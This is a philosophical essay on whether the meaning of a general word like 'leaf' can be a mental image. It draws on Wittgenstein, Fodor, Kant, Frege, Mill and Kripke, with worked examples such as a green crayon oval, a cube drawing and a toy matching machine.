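If the girl's father takes a crayon and draws a green oval about as long as his thumb, the oval could stand for leaves, the colour green, oval shapes, privet (a hedge plant with plain oval leaves) or drawings. The table shows which things fall under each of these.

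| Thing | Leaf | Green | Oval | Privet leaf | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow ginkgo leaf | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Green privet leaf | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| White oval soap | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Pencil sketch of a horse | no | no | no | no | yes |
| The green oval itself | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

All five columns go with the same drawing, and no two are alike. The last row is awkward for the view that a picture stands for whatever shares its features. The crayon oval is green, oval and a drawing, but it isn't a leaf, so on that view "leaf" should be one of the worse candidates.

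In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) returns to the leaf example from the *Blue Book* with this problem in mind. If the learner's general picture shows only what all leaf shapes have in common, he asks, what shape does it show? And which shade of green would be the sample of what all shades have in common?

A defender of the image model might suggest a schematic leaf, or a slip of pure green. Wittgenstein agrees that there could be such samples, but adds that a person can use the leaf as a schema or as the outline of one particular leaf, and the slip as a sample of everything greenish or only of pure green. What each one represents depends on how people use it. He then asks what shape the green sample should have. If it is rectangular, someone could take it as a sample of green rectangles. If we cut it irregularly to avoid this, someone could take it as a sample of irregularity.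 Any slip has some shape, so careful cutting won't solve the problem.

Telling the learner to look for what the examples have in common doesn't help much. In another remark, Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who shows several many-coloured pictures and says that the colour in all of them is yellow ochre. The learner can find the ochre patch in each picture. But if the teacher shows several shades of blue and says that their common colour is blue, the learner has no separate patch to find. Oak, ivy and ginkgo leaves seem more like the shades of blue, in that they have no separate common element for the learner to pick out.

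Someone who takes the oval as a sample of leaves in general may also see it differently from someone who takes it as a sample of privet leaves. Wittgenstein thinks this isn't so, but allows that it could be. It would only mean that, in our experience, people who see a leaf in a certain way also use it in a certain way. He grants that such connections exist. For example, someone who sees a drawing of a cube as a flat figure, a square with two rhombuses attached, may respond differently to "Bring me something like this" from someone who sees it in depth, but we learn of this connection by watching what people bring.

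Wittgenstein's best-known example is a drawing of a cube. Suppose the drawing comes to mind when you hear the word "cube", and you then point to a triangular prism and call it a cube. He argues that the picture does not rule this out, though it seems to, because it is easy to imagine a method of projection, a rule for getting from the picture to the thing, on which the picture fits the prism.

He does not give such a method, but one is easy to construct. We can say that a drawing fits a solid if it has one line for each of the solid's edges. The drawing of a square with two rhombuses has nine lines. The square has four, the first rhombus shares one of these and adds three, and the second shares two lines and adds two. A triangular prism also has nine edges, three around each end and three joining the ends, so the drawing fits it. The drawing does not fit a cube, which has twelve edges.

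Nobody uses that rule, and Wittgenstein does not suggest otherwise. We expect the drawing to be used in a certain way because people generally apply such drawings that way. He says we felt forced into this use only because no other had occurred to us. But two people could have the same picture in mind when they hear "cube" while one applies the word to cubes and the other to prisms. Wittgenstein thinks we would not say that the word means the same to both. If he is right, the picture they share cannot be the meaning.

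The green oval example doesn't need such an odd rule, because people sort things by colour, by outline and by species every day. This answers the possible objection that an argument relying on such a rule is of no practical interest.

### Three arguments from the *Blue Book*

Wittgenstein had made related points to his students twenty years earlier. Three of his arguments in the *Blue Book* bear on the application claim. In one, he invents the word "tove".

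1. A teacher points to a pencil and says "This is tove" to someone who has never heard the word.
2. What she sees and hears fits several explanations of the word: "This is a pencil", "This is round", "This is wood", "This is one" and "This is hard".
3. She could go on to use "tove" in any of these ways, and nothing in her view of the pencil rules out the others.
4. So seeing the pencil while she hears the word does not settle what the word means. A memory image of the pencil won't settle it either, since it contains no more than she saw.

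Wittgenstein makes the argument about the gesture, and the second half of step 4 extends it to images. He considers the objection that these interpretations are all English phrases and so presuppose a language. In reply, he imagines pointing out a banjo to someone who has never seen one. The word "guitar" may come into their mind, or an image of a similar instrument, or nothing at all. If we then ask them to pick a banjo from a collection and they do, we say they interpreted the word correctly. If they pick some other stringed instrument, we say they took "banjo" to mean "stringed instrument". In either case they may only have made a choice, although we are inclined to assume they also performed a separate act of interpreting.

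The "tove" argument shows that an example does not by itself determine what a word applies to. Even so, learners usually aren't baffled, and most people would guess that "tove" means "pencil". They may be naturally inclined to take a new word as the name of a whole object, or they may notice what the teacher is doing, but in either case something other than the look of the pencil makes the guess a good one.

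Wittgenstein's argument about the red patch starts with an order to fetch a red flower from a meadow. If you have been given only a word, how do you know which flower to bring? An obvious answer is that you carry a red image in your mind and compare the flowers with it. Wittgenstein says that one can search this way, and that a chart of coloured squares would do as well as an image. But he says that we usually just look around, walk up to a flower and pick it. He supports this with a different order, "Imagine a red patch".

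1. Suppose that nobody can obey an order containing the word "red" without first forming a red image to use as a pattern.
2. "Imagine a red patch" is an order containing the word "red".
3. So before she imagines the patch, a person must form another red image and then match the patch to it.
4. If she can form that other image directly from the word, she can already do what the order asks, and she needs no pattern. If she can't, she needs a still earlier image, and she never gets started.
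5. So there is at least one order containing "red" that she can obey without a prior image, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

This is a sound argument against the claim that a prior image is always necessary, but it does not show that nobody ever uses one. Wittgenstein makes the same point when he repeats the argument with the example of someone who has to take a yellow ball out of a bag. He denies only that the person must first imagine something yellow and then choose a ball to match.

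A defender could also accept the conclusion and limit the theory to things outside the mind. On this version, the word "red" calls up an image directly, by association, and the image then guides the search in the meadow. This is consistent, but the defender has conceded that a word can produce the right response without a pattern. The defender then needs a reason to think that "red" can't also bring the right flower to our attention without an image.

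In the third argument, Wittgenstein suggests replacing the mental image with something we can look at. He is responding to the idea that written signs can seem dead on their own and that a mental image brings them to life.

1. Suppose that a written word alone is dead, and that a mental image gives it life.
2. A painting can show whatever the image shows. A man could carry a sheet of colour samples in his pocket and look at the red one whenever he heard "red".
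3. So let the painted sample take the place of the mental image.
4. The word and the sample are now two marks on paper, and together they seem no more alive than the word did alone.
5. So what the image showed was not what gave life to the word.

This argument is effective against any view, such as the composite model, that explains meaning by the picture-like features of an image. Its weak point is step 2, since someone may say that a mental image has a power no painting has and is directly about leaves. Wittgenstein thinks this reply concedes his point, because the image seemed to give life to the word only as long as its workings were mysterious. He accepts that samples can be useful, and someone told to paint in Prussian blue may well need a chart to find the colour. But the chart helps because the painter knows how to use it, which fits Wittgenstein's suggestion that the life of a sign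 is its use.

Mental images and paintings may not be similar enough to exchange one for the other. In a later remark that Porto places at the head of his paper, Wittgenstein calls the idea of an "inner picture" misleading because we model it on outer pictures. This doesn't help the composite model, which models mental images on a photographic plate. Wittgenstein also noticed a difference that makes the painting a better standard than the image. Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, draws attention to a passage in the *Brown Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated shortly after the *Blue Book*. We can say that a material picture has stayed the same although it looks different to us, because somebody has kept it safely in a drawer. If the girl's image of a leaf changes between Monday and Friday, she has no comparable way to check it.

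### One picture fits many thoughts

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) also argued that pictures cannot serve as thoughts, although he disagreed with Wittgenstein about nearly everything else in this area. Fodor believed that people think in an inner code structured like a language. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he asks what picture could be the thought that John is fat. A picture of John with a bulging stomach also shows him with some height and in some posture, so it would suit the thought that he is tall, or that he is standing, equally well. Yet someone could believe one of these thoughts and doubt another. A sentence can mention John's weight and leave out his height, which a picture cannot easily do.

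The green oval likewise fits several thoughts, even if everybody agrees that it depicts one particular privet leaf and that they should read it in the ordinary way. It fits the thoughts that the leaf is green, that it is oval and that it is longer than it is wide. Fodor's argument is therefore independent of the one about the cube, in which Wittgenstein gets a different application by changing the method of projection. Fodor finds several thoughts for one picture without changing the method.

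Fodor also wrote that a picture of a man walking forwards up a hill corresponds equally well to a man sliding backwards down it. This example is less independent because, as Nyíri points out, it paraphrases a remark in the *Investigations* about an old man with a stick on a steep path. Wittgenstein adds that a Martian might describe the picture that way, and that he himself doesn't need to explain why we don't. Nyíri objects that Fodor left this part out and so made Wittgenstein sound more hostile to pictures than he was. He has a point, since Wittgenstein says in the full remark both that the picture can be read another way and that we normally have no doubt about how to read it.

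The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later used the same example, and in a passage that Nyíri quotes, he added that he would know what the images represented if they were his own. That seems right, since the girl does not wonder, when she imagines a leaf, whether she is imagining a green badge. But she doesn't learn that it is a leaf by inspecting the image, because an image of a badge might look the same.

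Wittgenstein makes a similar point about portraits. He says a portrait is of Mr N because the painter intended it to be of him. Resemblance does not settle the matter, since there are bad portraits of Mr N, and a drawing can look like someone by accident. The intention may consist in the circumstances that connect the picture with Mr N: someone asked for a portrait of him, and the painter sat down in front of him and set about copying his face. Wittgenstein does not think the intention is a special experience in the painter's mind.

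### Adding a rule for the picture

The natural fix is to add a rule for using the picture. On the back of the girl's card with the green oval, her father could write, "Ignore the colour and the exact outline. Use this for flat parts that grow from a stem." The card now seems to exclude green soap and horses.

But she has to apply the rule too. "Flat", "part", "grow" and "stem" are general terms. If understanding a general term consists in having a picture with a rule on the back, she needs a card for each of these words, and each card has more words on it. If her father draws the rule instead, say, as an oval joined by a line to a branch, she has a second picture. Wittgenstein considers this move in the case of the cube, where the method of projection might come to mind along with the drawing, perhaps as a sketch of two cubes with lines between them. He replies that he can imagine different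 applications of this sketch as well.

He also describes a builder's assistant who has a table with written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. The assistant has learned to run his finger straight across. Somebody else might match each sign with the picture one row down. We could add a diagram of arrows to show which way is correct, and then instructions for reading the arrows. A table with three rows allows six ways of giving each sign its own picture, and a table with ten rows allows more than three and a half million. The arrows rule out all but one of these, provided the reader follows them in the usual way.

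The regress depends on the premise that a person can use a guide to applying a sign only if something else determines how to interpret that guide. The picture then needs a rule, the rule needs a second rule, and no number of rules is enough. If the premise is false, the series can stop anywhere, including at the picture itself.

Wittgenstein uses a column of arrows to show why he rejects the premise. An arrow can show a man which way to walk. We could put a second arrow under it to show whether he should follow the first in the normal way or in reverse, and a third under that. However many arrows we add, nothing in the column interprets the bottom one. People want the meaning to be a "last interpretation" that needs no interpreting. If we say that the imagined arrow needs no interpretation but the drawn one does, we have only decided not to ask for an interpretation of the imagined arrow.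 We could have decided the same about the drawn one.

The argument does not imply that nobody understands arrows or leaves. Wittgenstein says that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances. He can imagine a man who always checks for an abyss behind his front door before stepping through it. The man may one day be right, but this doesn't make other people doubt their own doors. An explanation needs a further explanation only if someone would otherwise misunderstand it.

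The regress damages a theory that explains how a person uses a word correctly by giving her something else that she must use correctly. If the girl needs a rule to use her mental image of a leaf, she will need another rule to use that rule. If she can use the image correctly without a rule, then people can use some signs correctly without further help, and the word "leaf", which is also a sign, could be one of them.

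Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) had partly anticipated this. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he too says that no image could be adequate to the concept of a triangle. He holds that such concepts rest on a schema, a rule by which the imagination produces images. The concept of a dog, for example, gives the imagination a rule for sketching a four-footed animal of a certain sort without tying it to any one shape. A person with a schema for "leaf" could draw the green oval, then a fan, then a lobed shape.

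Kant's schema improves on the composite, because a rule for producing many images can be general in a way that no single image is. But the schema has to guide two different skills, producing images of leaves and classifying what you find on the ground. A few pages earlier, Kant himself says that general instructions for applying rules would be further rules, which would also require judgement to apply. He concludes that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot acquire from instruction alone, and gives the example of doctors and judges who know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

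If a schema is a formula that the mind consults, the regress starts again. It is more charitable to treat the schema as an ability, which avoids the regress. But then the images are things that a person with the concept can produce, and her grasp of the concept no longer consists in them. Kant calls the schema's workings an art hidden in the depths of the soul, and Hume had called his version magical, so neither claimed to have explained the ability.

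### A machine that compares without interpreting

A more modern reply avoids rules altogether. A coin-operated lock has a slot of a certain width and a spring of a certain strength, and the right coin releases the catch without the lock interpreting it. Perhaps the girl's brain compares what she sees with a stored image in the same way, by a purely physical process. In that case nobody has to interpret the image, and the regress never begins.

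This answers the regress, but it changes what does the explaining, as a toy machine can show. The machine stores the father's green oval and gives each new object two scores between 0 and 1, for how much its outline and its colour differ from the oval's. It takes a weighted average of the two scores and opens its gate if the result is 0.3 or less. The numbers below are invented.

| Object | Outline difference | Colour difference | Outline only | Colour only | Equal weights |
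|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privet leaf | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1, accepts | 0.1, accepts | 0.1, accepts |
| White oval soap | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1, accepts | 0.9, rejects | 0.5, rejects |
| Green ginkgo leaf | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8, rejects | 0.1, accepts | 0.45, rejects |

The machine accepts the privet leaf and the soap if all the weight is on outline, the two leaves if it is all on colour, and only the privet leaf if the weights are equal. The stored oval is the same in each case, so what the machine accepts depends on the weights and the threshold as well as the picture, and no one could work it out from the picture alone.

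The defender can accept this and say that having the concept means having both the stored image and the right process for comparing things with it. That is a reasonable theory of how people sort things, and Wittgenstein's arguments don't refute it. But on this theory the image is only one part of a mechanism, so understanding "leaf" is no longer the same as having the image.

What a mechanism does can also differ from what would be correct. Suppose dust on the lens makes the machine accept feathers as leaves. We call this a mistake because we know what people use the word "leaf" for, or what the builder wanted. The laws of physics don't provide that standard, since the dusty machine follows them just as the clean one does. The defender therefore needs a standard from outside the comparing process, whether from other speakers, the device's purpose or its history.

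Wittgenstein called such mechanisms hypothetical in the *Blue Book*, and in later work he gave the example of reading. Different mechanisms may be at work in a practised reader and in a beginner who is only pretending to read, but a teacher can say that a pupil has learned to read without knowing anything about the pupil's brain. On this view, scientists can still look for the mechanism.

### Images in use

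The arguments so far allow images many uses in thinking, as long as they are not treated as meanings. H. H. Price (1899–1984), a Welsh philosopher who taught at Oxford, defended images in *Thinking and Experience* (1953). He treated having a concept as a capacity and did not think that a concept was an image. The capacity shows when someone recognises an instance, uses a word or forms an image. An image can be useful in thinking as a kind of stand-in for an absent instance. If somebody asks the girl whether a ginkgo leaf would cover a teacup, she may picture the leaf over the cup and answer from that.

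This defence of images seems sensible. It fits what many people say, that they rely on images for questions about shape and arrangement, and it agrees with Wittgenstein that what matters is what a person does with an image. But it gives up the claim that a word's meaning is an image, because the girl has to know what a ginkgo leaf is before she can pick the right image to stand in for one. If she forms a poor image, she can correct it by looking at a leaf.

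The Hungarian philosopher Kristóf Nyíri thinks readers have exaggerated Wittgenstein's hostility to pictures. The usual view is that the later Wittgenstein thought pictures carry no meaning until words give them a use. Nyíri finds this tendency in Part I of the *Investigations* but a different one in Part II, which Wittgenstein wrote later. There Wittgenstein says that a child can talk to picture-people and treat them as it treats dolls. He also discusses a figure that can be seen as a white cross on black or a black cross on white, and imagines a child who cannot yet talk showing which way it sees the figure by pointing to a plain white or a plain black cross. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein had already contrasted pictures that we understand immediately with a telegram in cipher, which we have to translate before we would say we understood it.

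Nyíri also appeals to Wittgenstein's own use of diagrams. He says that Wittgenstein's manuscripts and typescripts contain some 1,300 of them, many used to explain philosophical points. The philosopher Andreas Roser argued that this practice would make no sense if Wittgenstein believed that images have no meaning until someone interprets them in words. Roser added that we could not speak of different applications of the same picture unless we could tell the picture apart from its applications. We can do this with the drawing of the cube, which has nine lines whether anyone applies it to cubes or to prisms. But those nine lines can fit more than one solid, so the drawing's structure does not determine which solid it applies to.

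Nyíri (2011), in *Image and Metaphor in the Philosophy of Wittgenstein*, says that Wittgenstein was aware of pictures as natural carriers of meaning. He relies partly on notes of conversations from 1938, in which Wittgenstein says that he gets into "an awful mess" if he gives up likeness as a criterion for portraits, since with some method of projection anything could be a portrait of anyone. Wittgenstein then asks what, if not ordinary similarity, could make a drawing a picture of his brother in America. Nyíri reads this as an admission that picturing ultimately depends on likeness. That reading may be right, but the notes are other people's, and Wittgenstein often voiced a temptation in order to examine it. He had said plainly in the *Blue Book* that similarity does not constitute our idea of a portrait. Other scholars whom Nyíri discusses, including Søren Kjørup and Oliver Scholz, use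 much of the same material to attribute to Wittgenstein a theory on which use is decisive. Nyíri himself says that the remarks never add up to a unified philosophy of pictures.

Nyíri is persuasive on the narrower point that we understand many pictures immediately and without words, and that Wittgenstein knew this. That counts against the idea that every picture has to be decoded, but it gives less support to the composite model, which requires a picture to stand for a whole kind and not just look like something. Most people who see the father's green oval will probably take it for a leaf immediately, but if he holds it up while teaching his daughter the names of colours, they will take it for a sample of green just as quickly.

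## Why words do not all work like proper names

Suppose that the girl in the park does have a clear image of a leaf and always applies it in the ordinary way. The meaning claim would still need support, because it says that this image is what "leaf" means. Wittgenstein's remark in the *Blue Book*, that we treat all words as proper names and then confuse the name's meaning with its bearer, suggests how someone might arrive at it. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

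1. "Vesuvius" means something because it names a mountain, and that mountain is its meaning.
2. Every meaningful word works in the same way, so there is one thing that "leaf" names, and that thing is its meaning.
3. No particular leaf can be that thing, because the word applies to the ivy leaf just as well as to the oak leaf.
4. So "leaf" must name a general leaf.
5. No tree grows a general leaf, so it must be in the mind of whoever understands the word, as some kind of image.

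Probably nobody has ever gone through these steps in order. Wittgenstein was describing a habit that he thought nouns encourage. Questions such as "What is length?" or "What is the number one?" make us feel that we ought to point to something, although we can't find anything to point to. In his words, "we try to find a substance for a substantive" (a noun).

Step 5 is optional. A follower of Plato could accept the first four steps and place the general leaf outside the mind, among the perfect and unchanging forms. The first four steps only lead people to look for an object, and a mental image is one of the objects they have proposed.

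Wittgenstein's *Investigations* opens with Saint Augustine's account of learning to talk as a child by noticing which things his elders moved towards when they made certain sounds. Wittgenstein finds in this account the idea that words name objects and sentences combine the names. He suspects that Augustine was thinking of people's names and nouns like "table" and "bread", and expected the other kinds of word to need no separate explanation.

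Wittgenstein invents a small language that Augustine's description does fit. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings the right stone. Perhaps a picture of a slab comes into the assistant's mind when he hears "slab" and helps him. But the builder calls out because he wants a slab, and if the assistant brings one without picturing it first, it would be strange to insist that he hadn't understood.

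### Mr N. N. and Excalibur

Section 40 of the *Investigations* argues against step 1. Wittgenstein says that when Mr N. N. dies, we say that the bearer of the name has died, not that its meaning has. If the name had lost its meaning when he died, the sentence "Mr N. N. is dead" would make no sense.

Wittgenstein had already separated the two ideas in his teaching of 1932–33. In notes published in *Lectures on Philosophy* (1979), he says that "bearer" and "meaning" have entirely different grammars, that is, different rules for their use. You can climb or photograph Vesuvius, but you can't climb the meaning of "Vesuvius", though you can explain it to a child.

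Philosophers had once drawn the opposite conclusion from the same observation. The sentence "Excalibur has a sharp blade" makes sense even when the sword lies in pieces. Someone who believes that a word needs an existing bearer will conclude that "Excalibur" can't be a real name, and that real names must stand for simple things that cannot break. Wittgenstein counts his own early "objects" and Bertrand Russell's "individuals" among these simple things.

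A mental image can also look like an indestructible bearer, because every leaf rots but a person can still picture one in winter. In a later remark, Wittgenstein considers someone who says that red cannot be destroyed, since we can always picture it even when nothing red is left. He asks what happens if you can no longer remember the colour. You have then lost the image, and the word loses its meaning for you, just as it might if you had relied on a colour sample and lost it.

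In a variation on the builder's language, each tool carries a mark, and the builder shows the assistant a mark to get the tool. The tool marked "N" breaks, and the builder, who doesn't know this, shows the sign "N". Wittgenstein says that nobody has settled whether the sign still has a meaning. If the assistant stands there at a loss, we might say that "N" has become meaningless. But if the two men had agreed that the assistant would shake his head whenever the builder asked for a broken tool, "N" would still have a use, even though its bearer is gone in both cases.

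### Five red apples

Step 2 is the claim that all meaningful words work like names. In the first section of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein adds a colour word to the shopping order from the *Blue Book*, which now reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples". He looks up "red" in a table and finds a colour sample next to it. Then he recites the number words up to "five", and at each one he takes out an apple that matches the sample.

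The shopkeeper does something different with each word. For "red" he uses a picture, and a mental picture might have worked too. For "five" he uses a series of words he knows by heart and an action he repeats. Wittgenstein asks what the word "five" means, and answers that its meaning was not in question, only how the shopkeeper used it.

If someone pictures five dots on hearing "five", that picture would fit the word "dots" equally well. The problem is worse for larger numbers, since nobody's image of 5,000 dots differs noticeably from their image of 4,999.

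"Not" is harder still. A picture of a bare twig might seem to show that there is no leaf on it, but it shows equally well that there is no bird and no snow. We could draw a leaf and put a cross through it, but then the viewer has to know that the cross means "not". "If" has a similar problem. Consider these two sentences:

- If this leaf is wet, it is slippery.
- This leaf is wet and slippery.

The same image of a wet, slippery leaf suits both, but only the first can be true of a dry leaf.

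In his 1932–33 lectures, Wittgenstein explains the meaning of "not" in another way, by the rules for using it. One rule is that two negations cancel out, so "It is not the case that this is not a leaf" means the same as "This is a leaf". Wittgenstein says that such rules make up the word's meaning rather than follow from a meaning it already has, so changing a rule would change the meaning. A person who follows these rules understands "not", whatever she does or doesn't picture.

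This damages the image theory less than it may seem, because a defender can limit the theory to words like "leaf" and "red". Locke had already done something similar in his short chapter *Of Particles*, where he says that besides the words that name ideas there are many others, such as "is", "is not" and "but", that show how the mind connects its ideas. Pointing out that "but" has no picture therefore does not refute him.

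If defenders of the view that all words work like names concede that "not" has a meaning without naming anything, they also concede that a word doesn't need to name something to have a meaning. They can no longer argue that "leaf" must name something because all words do, and have to give some special reason to think that "leaf" does.

### What a predicate does

There is reason to think that general words do not work like proper names. Removing the name from "Vesuvius is a volcano" leaves the predicate "is a volcano", and general terms are used mostly within predicates. The German mathematician and logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) thought that names and predicates have fundamentally different functions. *On Concept and Object* (1892) defends this distinction against the philosopher Benno Kerry, who thought that one thing could be both an object and a concept.

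Frege uses "concept" to mean whatever a predicate stands for, and he deliberately keeps this apart from anything psychological. So a concept in his sense is not something the girl acquires in the park, and the argument below concerns what the word does in a sentence.

Frege compares two sentences:

- The morning star is Venus.
- The morning star is a planet.

In "The morning star is Venus", "is" works like an equals sign. It has a name on each side, and we can swap the names to get "Venus is the morning star". In "The morning star is a planet", which looks the same except for its last words, "is" belongs to the predicate. We can't turn this sentence round, because in "A planet is the morning star" we aren't saying of planets what we said of the morning star in the original. German can even do without this second "is". In Frege's example, *dies Blatt ist grün*, "this leaf is green", can become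 *dies Blatt grünt*, with a verb in place of the adjective.

If "leaf" were a name for the general leaf in the girl's mind, "This is a leaf" would contain two names, one for the thing in her hand and one for the image. If "is" worked like an equals sign, the sentence would be false, since the ginkgo leaf is not an image. The defender will reply that the sentence means that the ginkgo leaf *matches* the image. But "matches" isn't a name. If we treat it as one, the sentence becomes a list of three names, for this thing, the general leaf, and the relation of matching, and a list of names doesn't state anything.

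Frege points out that "the number 2", "the concept prime number" and "the relation of an object to the concept it falls under" do not make a sentence in any order. At least one part of a thought has to be what he calls "unsaturated", meaning that it has a gap for something else to fill, as "… is a leaf" does. A defender of the image can accept this and put the gap in "… matches the general leaf". But if some expressions can have gaps, "… is a leaf" might as well be one of them, and then we don't need the general leaf to explain it.

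Frege's distinction between the properties of a thing and the *marks* of a concept helps with the old puzzle about the shape of a general triangle. The marks of a concept are the conditions for falling under it. Being positive, whole and less than 10 are properties of the number 2, and they are marks of the concept "positive whole number less than 10". But the concept itself is not positive, whole or less than 10. In the same way, growing from a stem may be a condition for being a leaf, but no concept grows from a stem. Step 4 requires something general that also has the properties of a leaf, which is why people asked what shape it was. Locke's triangle had to be neither equilateral nor scalene and somehow both. In Frege's logic, "triangle" stands for a concept, which has no sides, so the question of its shape doesn't come up.

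Frege's theory has a well-known difficulty. Kerry offered the sentence "The concept 'horse' is a concept easily attained". By Frege's rules, a singular phrase beginning with "the" stands for an object, so "the concept *horse*" does too, and Frege has to say that the concept *horse* is not a concept. He admitted that this was awkward, blamed it on language, and asked his readers not to begrudge him "a pinch of salt". *Horse Sense* (Wright 2012) treats the paradox as a serious threat to Frege's division of everything into objects and functions, with concepts counted among the functions.

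The argument about lists needs only the premise that a sentence can't consist entirely of names, so it doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. Frege accepted that predicates refer, but, as *What is a predicate* explains, he thought they refer to concepts by a different type of relation from the one between a name and its object.

### Ideas that differ and a sense that people share

Frege's other argument against mental images concerns communication. In *Sense and Reference*, which appeared in German in 1892 and in English in 1948, he distinguishes three things we might connect with a word. The reference of a name is the object it stands for. The sense is the way the name presents that object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they present it differently, so it took an astronomical discovery to show that they refer to the same planet. The third is the idea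 (*Vorstellung*, which Frege's translators gloss as "idea" or "image"), which belongs to one person's mind.

Frege uses the example of Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse. A painter, a rider and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name, but they can all talk about the same horse. He also compares reference, sense and idea to the moon and its images when someone looks at it through a telescope. The moon is like the reference. The image inside the telescope is like the sense, since it shows the moon from only one side but several people can look at it. The image on the observer's retina is like the idea, since each observer has his own.

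The father in the park pictures an oak leaf when he hears "leaf", and his daughter pictures an ivy leaf. He says, "All leaves fall in autumn", and she says, "No, they don't." She is contradicting him, and she is right. But if each of them meant their own image by "leaf", they would be talking about different things, and both could be right. Locke accepted something like this result for "covetousness", but it is much harder to accept for every general word.

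A defender might say that the two images need only be similar. Frege thought that we can sometimes discover differences between people's ideas but can't compare them exactly, because no one can have both ideas in one consciousness. That seems true, though a rough comparison may be enough for ordinary talk. A better question is whether people need similar images to understand each other. The father and daughter understand each other because they sort things in nearly the same way, and they could find this out by picking up leaves together without describing what they picture.

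Senses, as Frege describes them, aren't perfectly shared either. In a footnote, he allows that people may differ about the sense of "Aristotle". One person may take it to be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander", another "the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira". He thinks such differences are tolerable so long as the reference stays the same, although a perfect language wouldn't have them. In this case, speakers can understand each other because they are referring to the same man. The footnote weakens the claim that speakers share a sense, but it doesn't support the view that meanings are images.

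According to the lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense*, Frege also thought that a person can understand a name or other expression without knowing what it refers to. For example, anyone can understand "the oldest tree in the park" without knowing which tree it is.

### Asking about a word in a sentence

Eight years earlier, Frege had suggested that people turn to images when they consider words in isolation. In the introduction to *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884), he sets himself three rules: to keep the psychological apart from the logical, to ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence, and never to lose sight of the difference between concept and object. Anyone who breaks the second rule, he says, is "almost forced to take as the meaning of words mental images".

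*Philosophy and the Vision of Language* points out that Frege does not explain here why this is so. One likely reason is that a word on its own can only bring something to mind. If someone just says "leaf" to you, you can't agree, disagree or fetch anything. In "The leaf blocked the drain", you can ask what difference "leaf" makes, for example by replacing it with "coin" and checking whether the sentence is still true.

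Frege was mainly interested in numbers, which he says nobody can picture. He denies that this leaves number words without content, and his best example is the earth. Although the earth is a solid object, we cannot imagine it as we know it to be. Instead we picture a ball of moderate size and use it as a sign for the earth, knowing that the two are very different. So a person can think correctly about a thing even when their image of it is wrong in almost every respect.

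Frege's rule becomes false if we turn it into the doctrine that a word has no meaning outside a sentence. Baker and Hacker (2005), in *Contextual dicta and contextual principles*, object that we often ask what a single word means and find the answer in a dictionary. They are right, but we learn from the dictionary how to use the word in sentences, so the rule is still good advice for philosophers. Wittgenstein adopted it in a form that allows for dictionaries. He says that naming a thing only prepares us to say something about it, as putting a chess piece on the board only prepares us to move it.

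### Meaning as use

Wittgenstein already proposes an alternative in the *Blue Book*, that the life of a sign is its use. He warns against looking for the use "as though it were an object *co-existing* with the sign", which would repeat step 2. The use of "leaf" is spread over many occasions, none of which is the meaning of the word. The girl calls things leaves, takes the word back when her father shows her that one of them is a feather, asks for a leaf to put in her book, and says that the tree has lost its leaves.

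Section 43 of the *Investigations* has the best-known statement of this view, that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language." People often leave out the first half of the remark, where Wittgenstein says that this definition fits many of the ways we talk about meaning, but not all. He does not say there which cases he is leaving out. The remark is about how we use the word "meaning", and he doesn't offer it as a theory of every word.

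He adds that we sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer. This is consistent with section 40, because a way of explaining a meaning need not be the meaning. Pointing works when the learner already knows roughly what kind of word to expect. If you show someone a chess piece and say "This is the king", he learns how to use it only if he already knows the game, or at least what a piece in a game is. Similarly, a newcomer who hears "This is Mr N. N." already knows what people do with names.

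The phrase "meaning is use" is rather imprecise. A child who calls a feather a leaf is also using the word, so the use that fixes its meaning has to include other people's corrections, and Wittgenstein explains much of this only through examples. He also says little about how we understand new sentences. You can understand "Five yellow leaves blocked the bishop's drain" without having heard it before, presumably because you know the words and how they combine, and a theory of meaning should explain how that works.

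### Names that have only a bearer

Some philosophers accept a good deal of step 1. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a proper name is a mark we attach to a thing, and that it gives no information about the thing. His example is Dartmouth, a town at the mouth of the river Dart. If sand blocked the river's mouth or an earthquake moved it, the town could keep its name. In this respect, the name contributes only the town to the meaning of a sentence.

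The American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) revived much of this view in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. In his account, parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes along a chain of speakers. Someone far along the chain may know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of many people, and still refer to Feynman by using the name. Kripke was more cautious than some of his followers about whether a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence.

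Those who hold that a name's meaning is its bearer can reply that the argument about Mr N. N. rests on a confusion between having a bearer and having a bearer who exists now. The argument depends on the assumption that if the man is the meaning of the name, the name has no meaning once he is dead. But people can stand in relations to those who no longer exist. A woman can be the great-granddaughter of a man who died before her birth, and a name can likewise be the name of a man who died last week. "Mr N. N. is dead" means that this man was alive and no longer is, which can be true even though he no longer exists.

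This is a good reply. It accepts Wittgenstein's point that, in the ordinary sense of "meaning", it is odd to say that a meaning has died. But Mill's defender can give up the word and say that the man is what the name *contributes* to the truth or falsity of sentences, which nothing in section 40 rules out.

Names that never had a bearer are more difficult for Mill. Nineteenth-century astronomers gave the name "Vulcan" to a planet they thought orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury, but there is no such planet. "Vulcan does not exist" is meaningful and true, and separating the past from the present doesn't help, because Vulcan never existed. Frege's morning star and evening star are also a problem, since on Mill's view two names with the same bearer should contribute the same thing to a sentence. Mill's defenders have answers to both problems, but other philosophers dispute those answers.

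None of this is a reason to return to general images. Mill says that names are names of things, not of our ideas of them. When we say that the sun causes the day, we don't mean that our idea of the sun causes our idea of the day. He also treats general terms differently from proper names. "White" applies to snow, paper and other things, and it implies an attribute, whiteness, that they must have for the word to apply to them.

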